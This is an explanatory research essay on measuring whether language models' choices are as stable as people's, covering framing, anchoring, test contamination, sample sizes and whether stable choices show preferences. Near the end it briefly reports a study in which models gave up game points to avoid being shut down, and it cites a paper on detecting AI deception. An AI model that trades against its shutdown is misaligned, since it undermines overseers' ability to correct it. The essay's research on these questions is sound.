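A forced choice records a flip when a respondent moves from barely preferring A to barely preferring B. A slider would show how small the change was. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100 and then rate their confidence. The benchmarks allow only one correct label per question, but many answers fell in the middle of the scale, often with high confidence. A middling answer can therefore reflect a definite opinion rather than uncertainty.

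For a stability test, researchers could make people choose and then ask how strong their preference is, or offer "no preference" as a third answer. A small cost for choosing that answer, like the one Dohmen and Gerasimou attached to putting off a decision, would discourage people from using it to avoid thinking. The results should still include the ties. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time and still follow a steady strategy, but the patients are not indifferent to the outcome.

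People and models should also answer the same mixture of close and distant pairs. Cowley and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that people find too difficult or frustrating, because participants may stop trying, but Ying and colleagues advise benchmark designers to seek out questions that divide people. The second approach suits a stability test better. People mostly change their answers on contested pairs, so a baseline of easy pairs would show them hardly ever changing their minds.

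The same pair may not be equally close for people and a language model. A pair that most people find difficult may be easy for the model, which will then flip less often on it. Fitting scores to each respondent and comparing flip rates on pairs with the same score gap is circular for repeat flips, because the Bradley–Terry model measures gaps in units of the respondent's own noise. A gap of 0.5 implies a repeat flip rate of 47% for any respondent, however noisy. For repeat flips, the researcher needs a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on the respondent's noise, such as the number of features that favour each patient, which Keswani and colleagues used. Comparing pairs with the same score gap does work for reframing flips, because a person and a model that flip equally often on repeats of a pair can still differ in how often they flip when the wording changes.

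### When a wording carries information

Ying and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people give different answers to the same question. The question may be clear but hard to settle, or people may have understood it differently. Only the first kind of disagreement is evidence about their preferences. The same problem arises when one person answers two wordings of a question differently, because she may have taken them to mean different things.

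Researchers can check whether respondents understand two wordings as the same choice by asking factual questions after they choose, such as how many people will die under programme A. If the answers differ between the wordings, respondents were not choosing between the same options. Another group could read both wordings side by side and judge whether they describe the same options. Models should take both checks too, since they may misread different wordings than people do.

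Experiments on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, show why this matters. Bose scored the pull from 0, for no influence, to 1, for an estimate equal to the arbitrary number. People score about 0.49. gpt-oss-120B scored exactly 0 on facts it knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities. The high scores may reflect sensible use of the number rather than extreme bias, because nobody can know the value of an invented quantity and the prompt gave no other clue.

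A safer test adds something that cannot be a clue. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. They told it the sum of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. The average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice came to 2 and 6.81 months when they came to 12. The dice have no bearing on the crime, so the whole difference counts as instability. In the human study that inspired the test, legal professionals gave sentences about two and a half months longer after a 9 than after a 3. For Jev, that difference was 0.3 months. But Jev and the legal professionals did not judge the same case on the same scale, so this isn't a matched comparison either.

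### Familiar test questions

Many texts describe the disease problem along with the answers people gave. A language model that shows the framing effect may therefore be responding to the wording or reproducing a result from its training data. Bose tried to separate these explanations by varying the prompts given to gpt-oss-120B. Half said that the task was a framing experiment, and half presented it as routine work. The story was either the original disease outbreak or an invented logistics failure with the same structure.

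| Framing gap | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented logistics failure | 2 points | 79 points |

The gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment was 50 points. A researcher who named the experiment would have concluded that the model is more easily swayed than people, and one who didn't would have concluded that wording has no effect on it. Naming the experiment raises the smallest possible excess in flips on the disease problem from almost nothing to 38 points.

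The gap was smaller for the disease outbreak (62 points) than for the invented story (79 points), but it should have been larger if the model had been reciting the published percentages. The model may still have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to gamble when they read about losses, and may have imitated them. Naming the wrong experiment would help to test this, and Bose proposes it as a next step. The difference between the two gaps is weaker evidence than the effect of the name, because it comes from one story of each kind and a single model.

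The 2-point gaps don't prove that the model is unaffected by wording. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model took the sure option nearly every time in both framings. It evidently preferred that option so strongly that a moderate effect of wording would not have shown. Pairs with such a strong preference usually have this problem, which can be addressed by varying the odds until the model sometimes takes the gamble.

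Naming the experiment affects only some models. Bose also ran Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either case. But when a prompt described Llama 3.3 70B as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed on 46% of the original line questions and only 4% of equivalent questions about invented symbols. One would expect this difference from a model that had learned the particular experiment.

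A small edit to a familiar question can reverse the result. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether it is more probable that a person has a certain occupation, or that she has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. The second can't be more probable, because everyone who fits it also fits the first, but people often choose it. Jev answered the original question correctly 500 times out of 500. When the researchers edited the question without changing its logic, Jev answered incorrectly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

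This question has a correct answer, so the result concerns reasoning more than preference, but it shows the same limit of repeating a question. Jev's repeat flip rate was zero on both versions, yet its 500 answers to either one could not have been used to predict its answers to the other. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was wrong in 54% of its answers, but it was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. A researcher with only one new scenario could have reported an error rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the scenario.

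Jev's answers to the disease problem show a subtler reversal. It chose the sure programme in all 500 answers about gains and in 485 of 500 about losses, so a count of choices shows almost no framing effect. But changing the wording from gains to losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky programme by 34 points on average. In an edited version of the problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points, and the choice never changed. As with temperature 0, when a model always reports its most likely option, its choices don't reflect any shift in probability that doesn't cross 50%. Where a model gives probabilities, researchers should report them next to the choices.

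Ying and colleagues recommend using well-known psychological tests only as inspiration for new tasks. For a human baseline, that means writing several new items for each familiar one and giving all of them to people and models, without naming the effect. People who take many surveys may know the disease problem too, so it is worth asking them at the end whether they recognised any of the items. If people respond the same way to the old and new items but the model doesn't, the model's familiarity with the old items is the likely reason.

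### Why gambles may be the wrong baseline for moral choices

Most of the evidence on human consistency comes from gambles. Using those rates for every kind of question would be reasonable if people who are consistent about money were also consistent about everything else. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China.

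In one experiment, 302 customers made 22 decisions of each of three kinds: splitting tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out; splitting tokens between themselves and a stranger; and dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Prices changed between decisions, so a customer's choices could contradict each other. For example, she might buy one basket when she could have had another for less, then do the reverse after the prices changed. Chen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all her choices, and 0.95 means that the budgets would have to shrink by 5% to remove the contradictions.

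The correlations between the scores were modest:

| Kinds of decision | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Risk and sharing | 0.41 |
| Risk and food | 0.31 |
| Sharing and food | 0.25 |

If the scores follow bell curves, someone in the more consistent half on risk has about a 64% chance of being in the more consistent half on sharing. The chance is 59% for sharing and food, and would be 50% if consistency in the two areas were unrelated.

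The link disappeared outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues compared how consistent another 1,055 customers were in their decisions about risk and in two years of real purchases of meat and vegetables. The correlation was close to zero on all four measures of consistency, although the average score was about 0.94 in both settings.

This is partly because supermarket purchases are an unreliable measure of consistency. People's scores from two periods of shopping correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, so their correlation with the experiment could hardly exceed 0.4 even if consistency were a single fixed trait. Chen and colleagues also compared each person's choices with random rearrangements of those choices. In the risk task, 77% of people were clearly more consistent than chance, but only 23% were in the supermarket. Such noise lowers correlations, so the true links between domains are probably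 stronger than measured.

None of these tasks is a moral dilemma. The closest is sharing tokens with a stranger, which is still quite different from deciding who gets a kidney. If consistency carries over only partly from gambling to sharing money within the same hour, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to life-and-death decisions. Hollard and colleagues also found no correlation between three kinds of inconsistency in choices about gambles. The baseline for a model's moral choices should therefore be people making the same moral choices.

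### Which baselines to collect

A fair human baseline needs separate figures for repeating a question, reframing it, and asking it again after a delay, because each measures something different. Simulated respondents are also useful, because they show what score a method gives when the researcher knows the respondents' true preferences.

| Baseline | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
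| Repeat answers | The same people, minutes apart | How noisy choices are under each framing |
| Reframed answers | The same people in both framings | Excess flips, once the repeats are subtracted |
| Delayed answers | The same people, a week or more later | The effect of forgetting and of changes of mind |
| Lay people | A sample of the public | Whether the model is as steady as its users |
| Experts | For kidneys, transplant doctors | Whether it is as steady as the people it might advise |
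| Coin-flipper | Simulation | The score that requires no preferences at all |
| Noisy chooser with a single ranking | Simulation from each respondent's fitted scores | How many contradictions noise alone produces |
| Fixed-rule chooser | Simulation | The best score that the method can give |

Delay can affect a model's answers as well as a person's. A model doesn't change on its own over a week, but its developer may change the service behind it. Imperatrice and colleagues collected answers to the original and edited questions in separate runs and could not rule out such a change between them. Asking some of the same questions at the start and end of a study would help to detect it.

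Whether the baseline should come from lay people or experts depends on the claim. Boerstler and colleagues' participants had no stake in the decisions, and the researchers think doctors or kidney patients might show a different amount of instability. Experts would be the natural baseline for a model that advises hospitals.

The baseline should include a random chooser for comparison, because some measures give high scores to almost anyone. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of random decisions for the risk task, and only 1.5% scored above 0.9, so random choice is unlikely to explain the customers' average of 0.94. On budgets where high scores are easier to get, a random chooser might have scored just as well.

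To test whether people's decision rules change between sessions, Boerstler and colleagues compared people with an artificial respondent that uses a fixed rule to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. It picks whoever has waited longer and breaks ties by elderly dependents, then years of life gained, then obesity, then working hours. Although the rule never changes, the statistical models fitted to the respondent's separate sessions agreed on an average of only 88.6% of pairs. For people, the average was 79.6%, with a range of 63% to 90%. People were therefore about 20 points short of perfect agreement, but only 9 points short of the artificial respondent.

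This ceiling depends on the decision rule. Someone who adds up all five features may be harder for a statistical model to learn than someone who checks them one at a time, and would then score lower without being less consistent. A better ceiling would come from simulating each participant with her own estimated weights and no noise. The simulated respondents should also answer as many questions as the real ones. The noisy chooser needs the same amount of noise as the respondent, or a model at temperature 0 will look impressive beside a much noisier simulation.

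### How many people?

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, say that researchers should ideally work out the number of participants from a power calculation. They take the advice from a 2025 paper on human baselines by Wei and colleagues. A power calculation gives the sample needed to detect a difference of a certain size. Suppose two groups have flip rates p and q, with an average of r. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

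n = [1.96 √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

independent comparisons between two answers. For flip rates of 20% and 30%, n is about 293. For 20% and 25% it is about 1,094, so halving the difference takes nearly four times as many.

Comparisons from one person are not independent, because some people flip more than others. If each person makes m comparisons, and any two of those have a correlation of ρ, the total number of comparisons must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 60 comparisons per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 6.9, so the group needs about 2,022 comparisons, or 34 people.

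| Comparisons per person | People needed if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 293 | 293 | 293 |
| 10 | 30 | 56 | 83 |
| 60 | 5 | 34 | 63 |
| 600 | 1 | 30 | 59 |

Asking each person more questions soon helps very little. With a correlation of 0.1, asking ten times as many questions per person would reduce the number of people needed by only four. A researcher who ignored the correlation would think five people were enough.

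The right value of ρ is uncertain. The published counts from the kidney study imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 when the same people answer the same contested pair repeatedly. The correlation should be lower across different pairs, since a pair that one person finds difficult may be easy for another. A pilot study could estimate ρ.

These numbers are for comparing two groups of people, such as doctors and the public. Comparing people's average flip rate with one model's takes roughly half as many people, because a researcher can measure the model's rate almost exactly by running it more times. The calculation applies only to the pairs in the test. Jev's results show that conclusions about moral choices in general require many different pairs as well as many people.

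Estimating where the model ranks among individual people takes a larger sample than comparing it with the human average. The estimated share of people who flip more often than the model has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points with 34 participants and 7 with 200. Even if none of the 34 flipped as often as the model, up to about 8% of the population might.

Each person also has to answer enough questions. Suppose people's true flip rates average 25% and typically differ from that by 14 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. With 10 comparisons each, chance would widen the observed spread to about 19 points, and an unusually unstable model might look ordinary. With 60 comparisons each, the observed spread would be about 15 points, close to the true 14.

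The work is manageable for participants. Asking about 60 pairs twice each requires 120 answers, and people in the larger part of the kidney study took an average of 8.5 seconds on each repeated pair. At that pace, the answers would take 17 minutes, or 34 if everyone saw each pair twice in each of two framings, not counting filler questions.

### What researchers should report

Readers often cannot tell how good a human baseline is. Cowley and colleagues found that some well-known claims about models beating people were published without the number of participants or any measure of how much the participants varied. One claim about classifying images was based on a single person.

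The STREAM standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but most of its requirements for baselines suit stability tests with small additions.

| What STREAM asks for | What a stability test should add |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how they were recruited | How many dropped out or were excluded, and under what rule |
| Results with a measure of uncertainty | The flip rate of every individual, and results for every pair |
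| Differences between the human test and the model's test | Number of repeats, access to earlier answers, and whether respondents could decline |
| Time allowed and resources available | The delay between repeats |
| Incentives and time spent per question | Flip rates by round |
| Model version, prompts and sampling settings | Refusals, and whether each question began a new conversation |

Incentives matter here for a different reason than in a test of knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who don't try will lower the human baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a stability test, careless people reverse their choices more often, which makes the model look more stable than it is.

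*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM's criteria with three model reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and found noticeable differences. The standard allows researchers to leave out a human baseline if they explain why and offer another point of comparison. For stability, simulated respondents can provide that comparison at almost no cost. They can show that a model's choices are better than random or worse than those a fixed rule would produce, but only human answers can show whether its flip rate would be unusual for a person.

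## If a model is as unstable as a person, does it have preferences in the same sense?

A model that reverses its choices no more often than people do might have preferences in the same sense, but the matching rates don't show that it does. They only remove one reason for doubt. We credit people with preferences because of many other things they do, such as paying for things and working to get them. In the most direct test of whether language models work harder for outcomes they choose, the models did not.

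### The argument from parity

According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, a model whose choice changes with the order of the options isn't expressing a preference. That would be a harsh standard for people, who change 10 to 30% of their choices between gambles even when the question stays the same. The argument from parity starts from this fact:

1. People change some of their choices when a researcher repeats or rewords a question.
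2. We still say that people have preferences.
3. So a respondent can change some choices and still have preferences.
4. If a model changes its choices about as often as people do, its flips alone are no reason to say that it has none.

The argument works, but its conclusion is modest. A simple program can match people's flip rate by using a random utility model with random scores and the right amount of noise. The program will also ignore the order of the options and follow a single ranking. Few people would say that such a program wants one kidney patient to live rather than another.

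People and animals differ from this program because we know a good deal about what drives them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about beliefs. Animals feed, flee, fight and mate, so an observer who sees a dog approach unattended food can infer what the dog believes. Researchers disagree about which drives a language model has, if any. In ordinary conversation, there is also no clear line between a model saying something and doing it. A person who wavers between two jobs still turns up for work and spends the salary, whereas survey answers may be the only evidence we have about a model.

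### Constructed preferences

One reply is that people's preferences are less settled than the argument assumes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on Slovic (1995), who argued that people don't have complete rankings in mind and instead build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

The reversals between choosing and pricing are good evidence for Slovic's view that the task helps to create the preference. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people give fairly steady answers within each task, which fits this view. But people could still have a ranking beforehand that one of the tasks distorts in the same way every time.

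Ghafouri and colleagues also cite the political scientist Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations about a political issue and answer from the ones that come to mind. The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models has a similar structure. If people who construct their answers this way count as having preferences, it is hard to see why a model that does so should not.

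What a respondent constructs an answer from still matters. Someone who chooses between patients by thinking of the waiting list on Monday and of years of life on Tuesday is weighing two things that matter to her, whereas a respondent who picks whichever patient is listed first isn't weighing anything about the patients. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can reveal a real but weak preference. They object to treating all variation as a sign of weak preference, because some people have no preference and others respond to surface wording.

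A more generous theory would count even some responses to wording as preferences. In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a person's utility can depend on the description of an outcome as well as on the outcome itself. A respondent who dislikes choosing an option described in terms of deaths would then have a stable preference about descriptions, and the disease problem would reveal it. This is plausible for words with moral weight. But if every reaction to wording counts, almost no pattern of answers could show that a respondent lacks preferences.

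### Discovered preferences

Another reply is that people do have stable preferences but need practice and incentives to find them. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people flip on unfamiliar questions because they are inexperienced, and a fair test would look at their choices after they have had time to learn.

The evidence from people is mixed. Practice made choices more consistent in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, and Chu and Chu's participants stopped reversing their preferences after losing money. But reversals persisted with real payments in Plott's own earlier experiment with Grether, and after market experience in an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. Growing consistency is also weak evidence that people are discovering their preferences, since they may only have settled on a simple rule.

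The hypothesis is harder to apply to a language model. A model that receives every question in a new conversation can't learn from its earlier answers. The small open models that Song and colleagues tested became less consistent when shown their recent choices.

Incentives are also a problem, because it is unclear what would count as a reward for a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave the choice consequences by having 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. At the same output length, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. These choices are better evidence than choices between imaginary outcomes, but Wang and colleagues use "preference" only for a disposition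 to choose. They take no position on whether the models experience anything, and they had no human participants.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People sometimes answer without having any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse, who found in 1964 that some people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "don't know" as an answer can change a survey's results dramatically.

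Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when people rate or compare models' responses. Developers use these judgements to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the PRISM ratings dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of inattention or confusion, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anybody could hold a preference about the exchange, which made it likely that they would classify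 greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, as they did in all 18 such cases.

In PluriHarms, another collection, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. They attribute this to wording, but much of the difference could be noise. On the pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average moved by only about one point because people moved in both directions, as they would if their ratings varied randomly. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the amount of noise is unknown.

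Their own framing survey adds very little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of equivalent requests. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, and one of the two differences was statistically significant. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, but with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The survey also didn't repeat any request in identical words.

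The survey's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The published spread implies that the larger of the two average shifts was at least 26 points. If only two people moved by 15 points or more, both must have moved across almost the entire scale, and the other thirteen must all have moved nearly 15 points in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues show that some of the answers used to train models are unstable, but not that most of them reflect no preference. They expect people's preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. Their distinction still matters for the argument from parity, because a model that flips as often as people do on questions they have no opinion about has only matched people who lack a preference. A baseline can support the argument only if there is some other reason to think the people in it cared about the options.

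### Does a stable choice show a preference?

Even very stable choices don't prove that a model has preferences, because they can come from a fixed habit. For example, a model that always picks the first option looks just as stable until the options are swapped.

Such habits are common. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the question there at least 76% of the time if two questions were equally attractive. Seven showed a bias this strong when choosing between work tasks. Across all the models, more capable ones tended to have fewer preference cycles, but for work tasks there was no clear trend once the researchers left out those seven.

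*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) suggests reading the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, a check that isn't possible with people. An indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each answer a probability of one half.

Swapping the order of the options doesn't expose every habit. A respondent who always picks the alphabetically first option will pass tests of repetition, order and transitivity, because alphabetical order is a consistent ranking.

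*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why no test of coherence can solve this problem. It discusses theorems proving that choices obey certain rules if and only if some objective exists that would produce them. One of these, Afriat's theorem, covers purchases at changing prices. If a shopper's purchases never contradict each other, she could have been maximising some scale of values, but many different scales usually fit the same purchases. A shopper who always spends half her budget on each of two goods passes the test, whether she values both goods or splits every budget in half without thinking about them.

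Andrews also reports that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored above 0.997 out of 1 on this kind of consistency, higher than people in similar experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a high score was easier to get. But if consistency were enough to establish preferences, GPT-3.5 would have a stronger claim to them than the people it was compared with.

Even when a model's choices clearly depend on the options, it can be unclear what it is choosing. Wang and colleagues found that models nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they write when free to write anything, a preference the researchers call seeking leisure. However, a language model wrote those questions, while people wrote the alternatives. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have been choosing based on style.

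### Do models work for what they choose?

If a ranking reflects a model's preferences, offering it a top-ranked outcome as a reward should increase its effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. First they asked each model to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. They fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of choices on held-out pairs.

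Then the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcome the sponsor would fund.

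For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Text expected to differ | How often it won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal for maximum effort | Appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

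A preferred outcome made no detectable difference, since the 95% confidence interval (48.7% to 53.6%) includes 50%. The judges called more than half of these pairs ties, so any effect across all the texts must be even smaller.

There are several possible objections:

- The models may already have been writing as well as they could. The appeal for effort produced better texts, so they had room to improve.
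- The outcomes may not have been attractive enough. Larger gaps in the fitted scores didn't reliably lead to more wins, although the preferred outcome did win 57% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.
- The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did make the texts worse. But a model trained to avoid certain subjects could react to the words without believing that anyone would fund anything.
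- Developers train models to write well whatever is at stake, which could cut the link between wanting an outcome and working for it. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test models without this training.
- Nobody knows how people would respond. A professional translator might do equally careful work whether the sponsor planned to save giraffes or cockroaches, and nobody would conclude that she had no preference between them.

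The last objection seems the most serious, because no human took the test that the models were expected to pass. Even so, the study shows that a ranking that predicts choices very well may not predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such rankings aren't evidence of desires like those of people or animals. It is safer to conclude only that the rankings did not motivate these seven models in these tasks. The study didn't include the most advanced models.

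Other tests of behaviour give mixed results. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and their refusals, but had little consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested whether models would trade one thing for another, for example by giving up points in a game to avoid being shut down. Of 48 combinations of model and trade-off type, 5 showed meaningful coherence and 26 showed no detectable preference.

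### What a human baseline can establish

Suppose 200 people and a model answer the same pairs, and the model has more excess flips than 120 of the people. A researcher can then say that the model's instability is ordinary for a person on those questions. Anyone who denies that the model has preferences would need a reason other than this instability.

A model with human-like values, a model that imitates typical survey answers, and the program with random numbers would all give the same result. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the choices carry over to new situations and whether the model gives anything up to get what it chose. Even if the model had flipped more than all 200 people, it might still have preferences, because a high temperature or a strong pull towards the first option can obscure a clear ranking. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*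 (2026) reports something similar for beliefs. Less capable models gave inconsistent answers across different kinds of question, but the answers could sometimes be read as the same underlying estimate on different scales.

Comparing a model with a person also assumes that each is a single respondent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested this assumption by letting a model begin reasoning and then continuing from that point in several separate copies. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so it can be useful to distinguish one copy's beliefs from the underlying model's. If preferences behave the same way, two conversations that reach opposite choices could be more like two people who disagree than one person who changed her mind.
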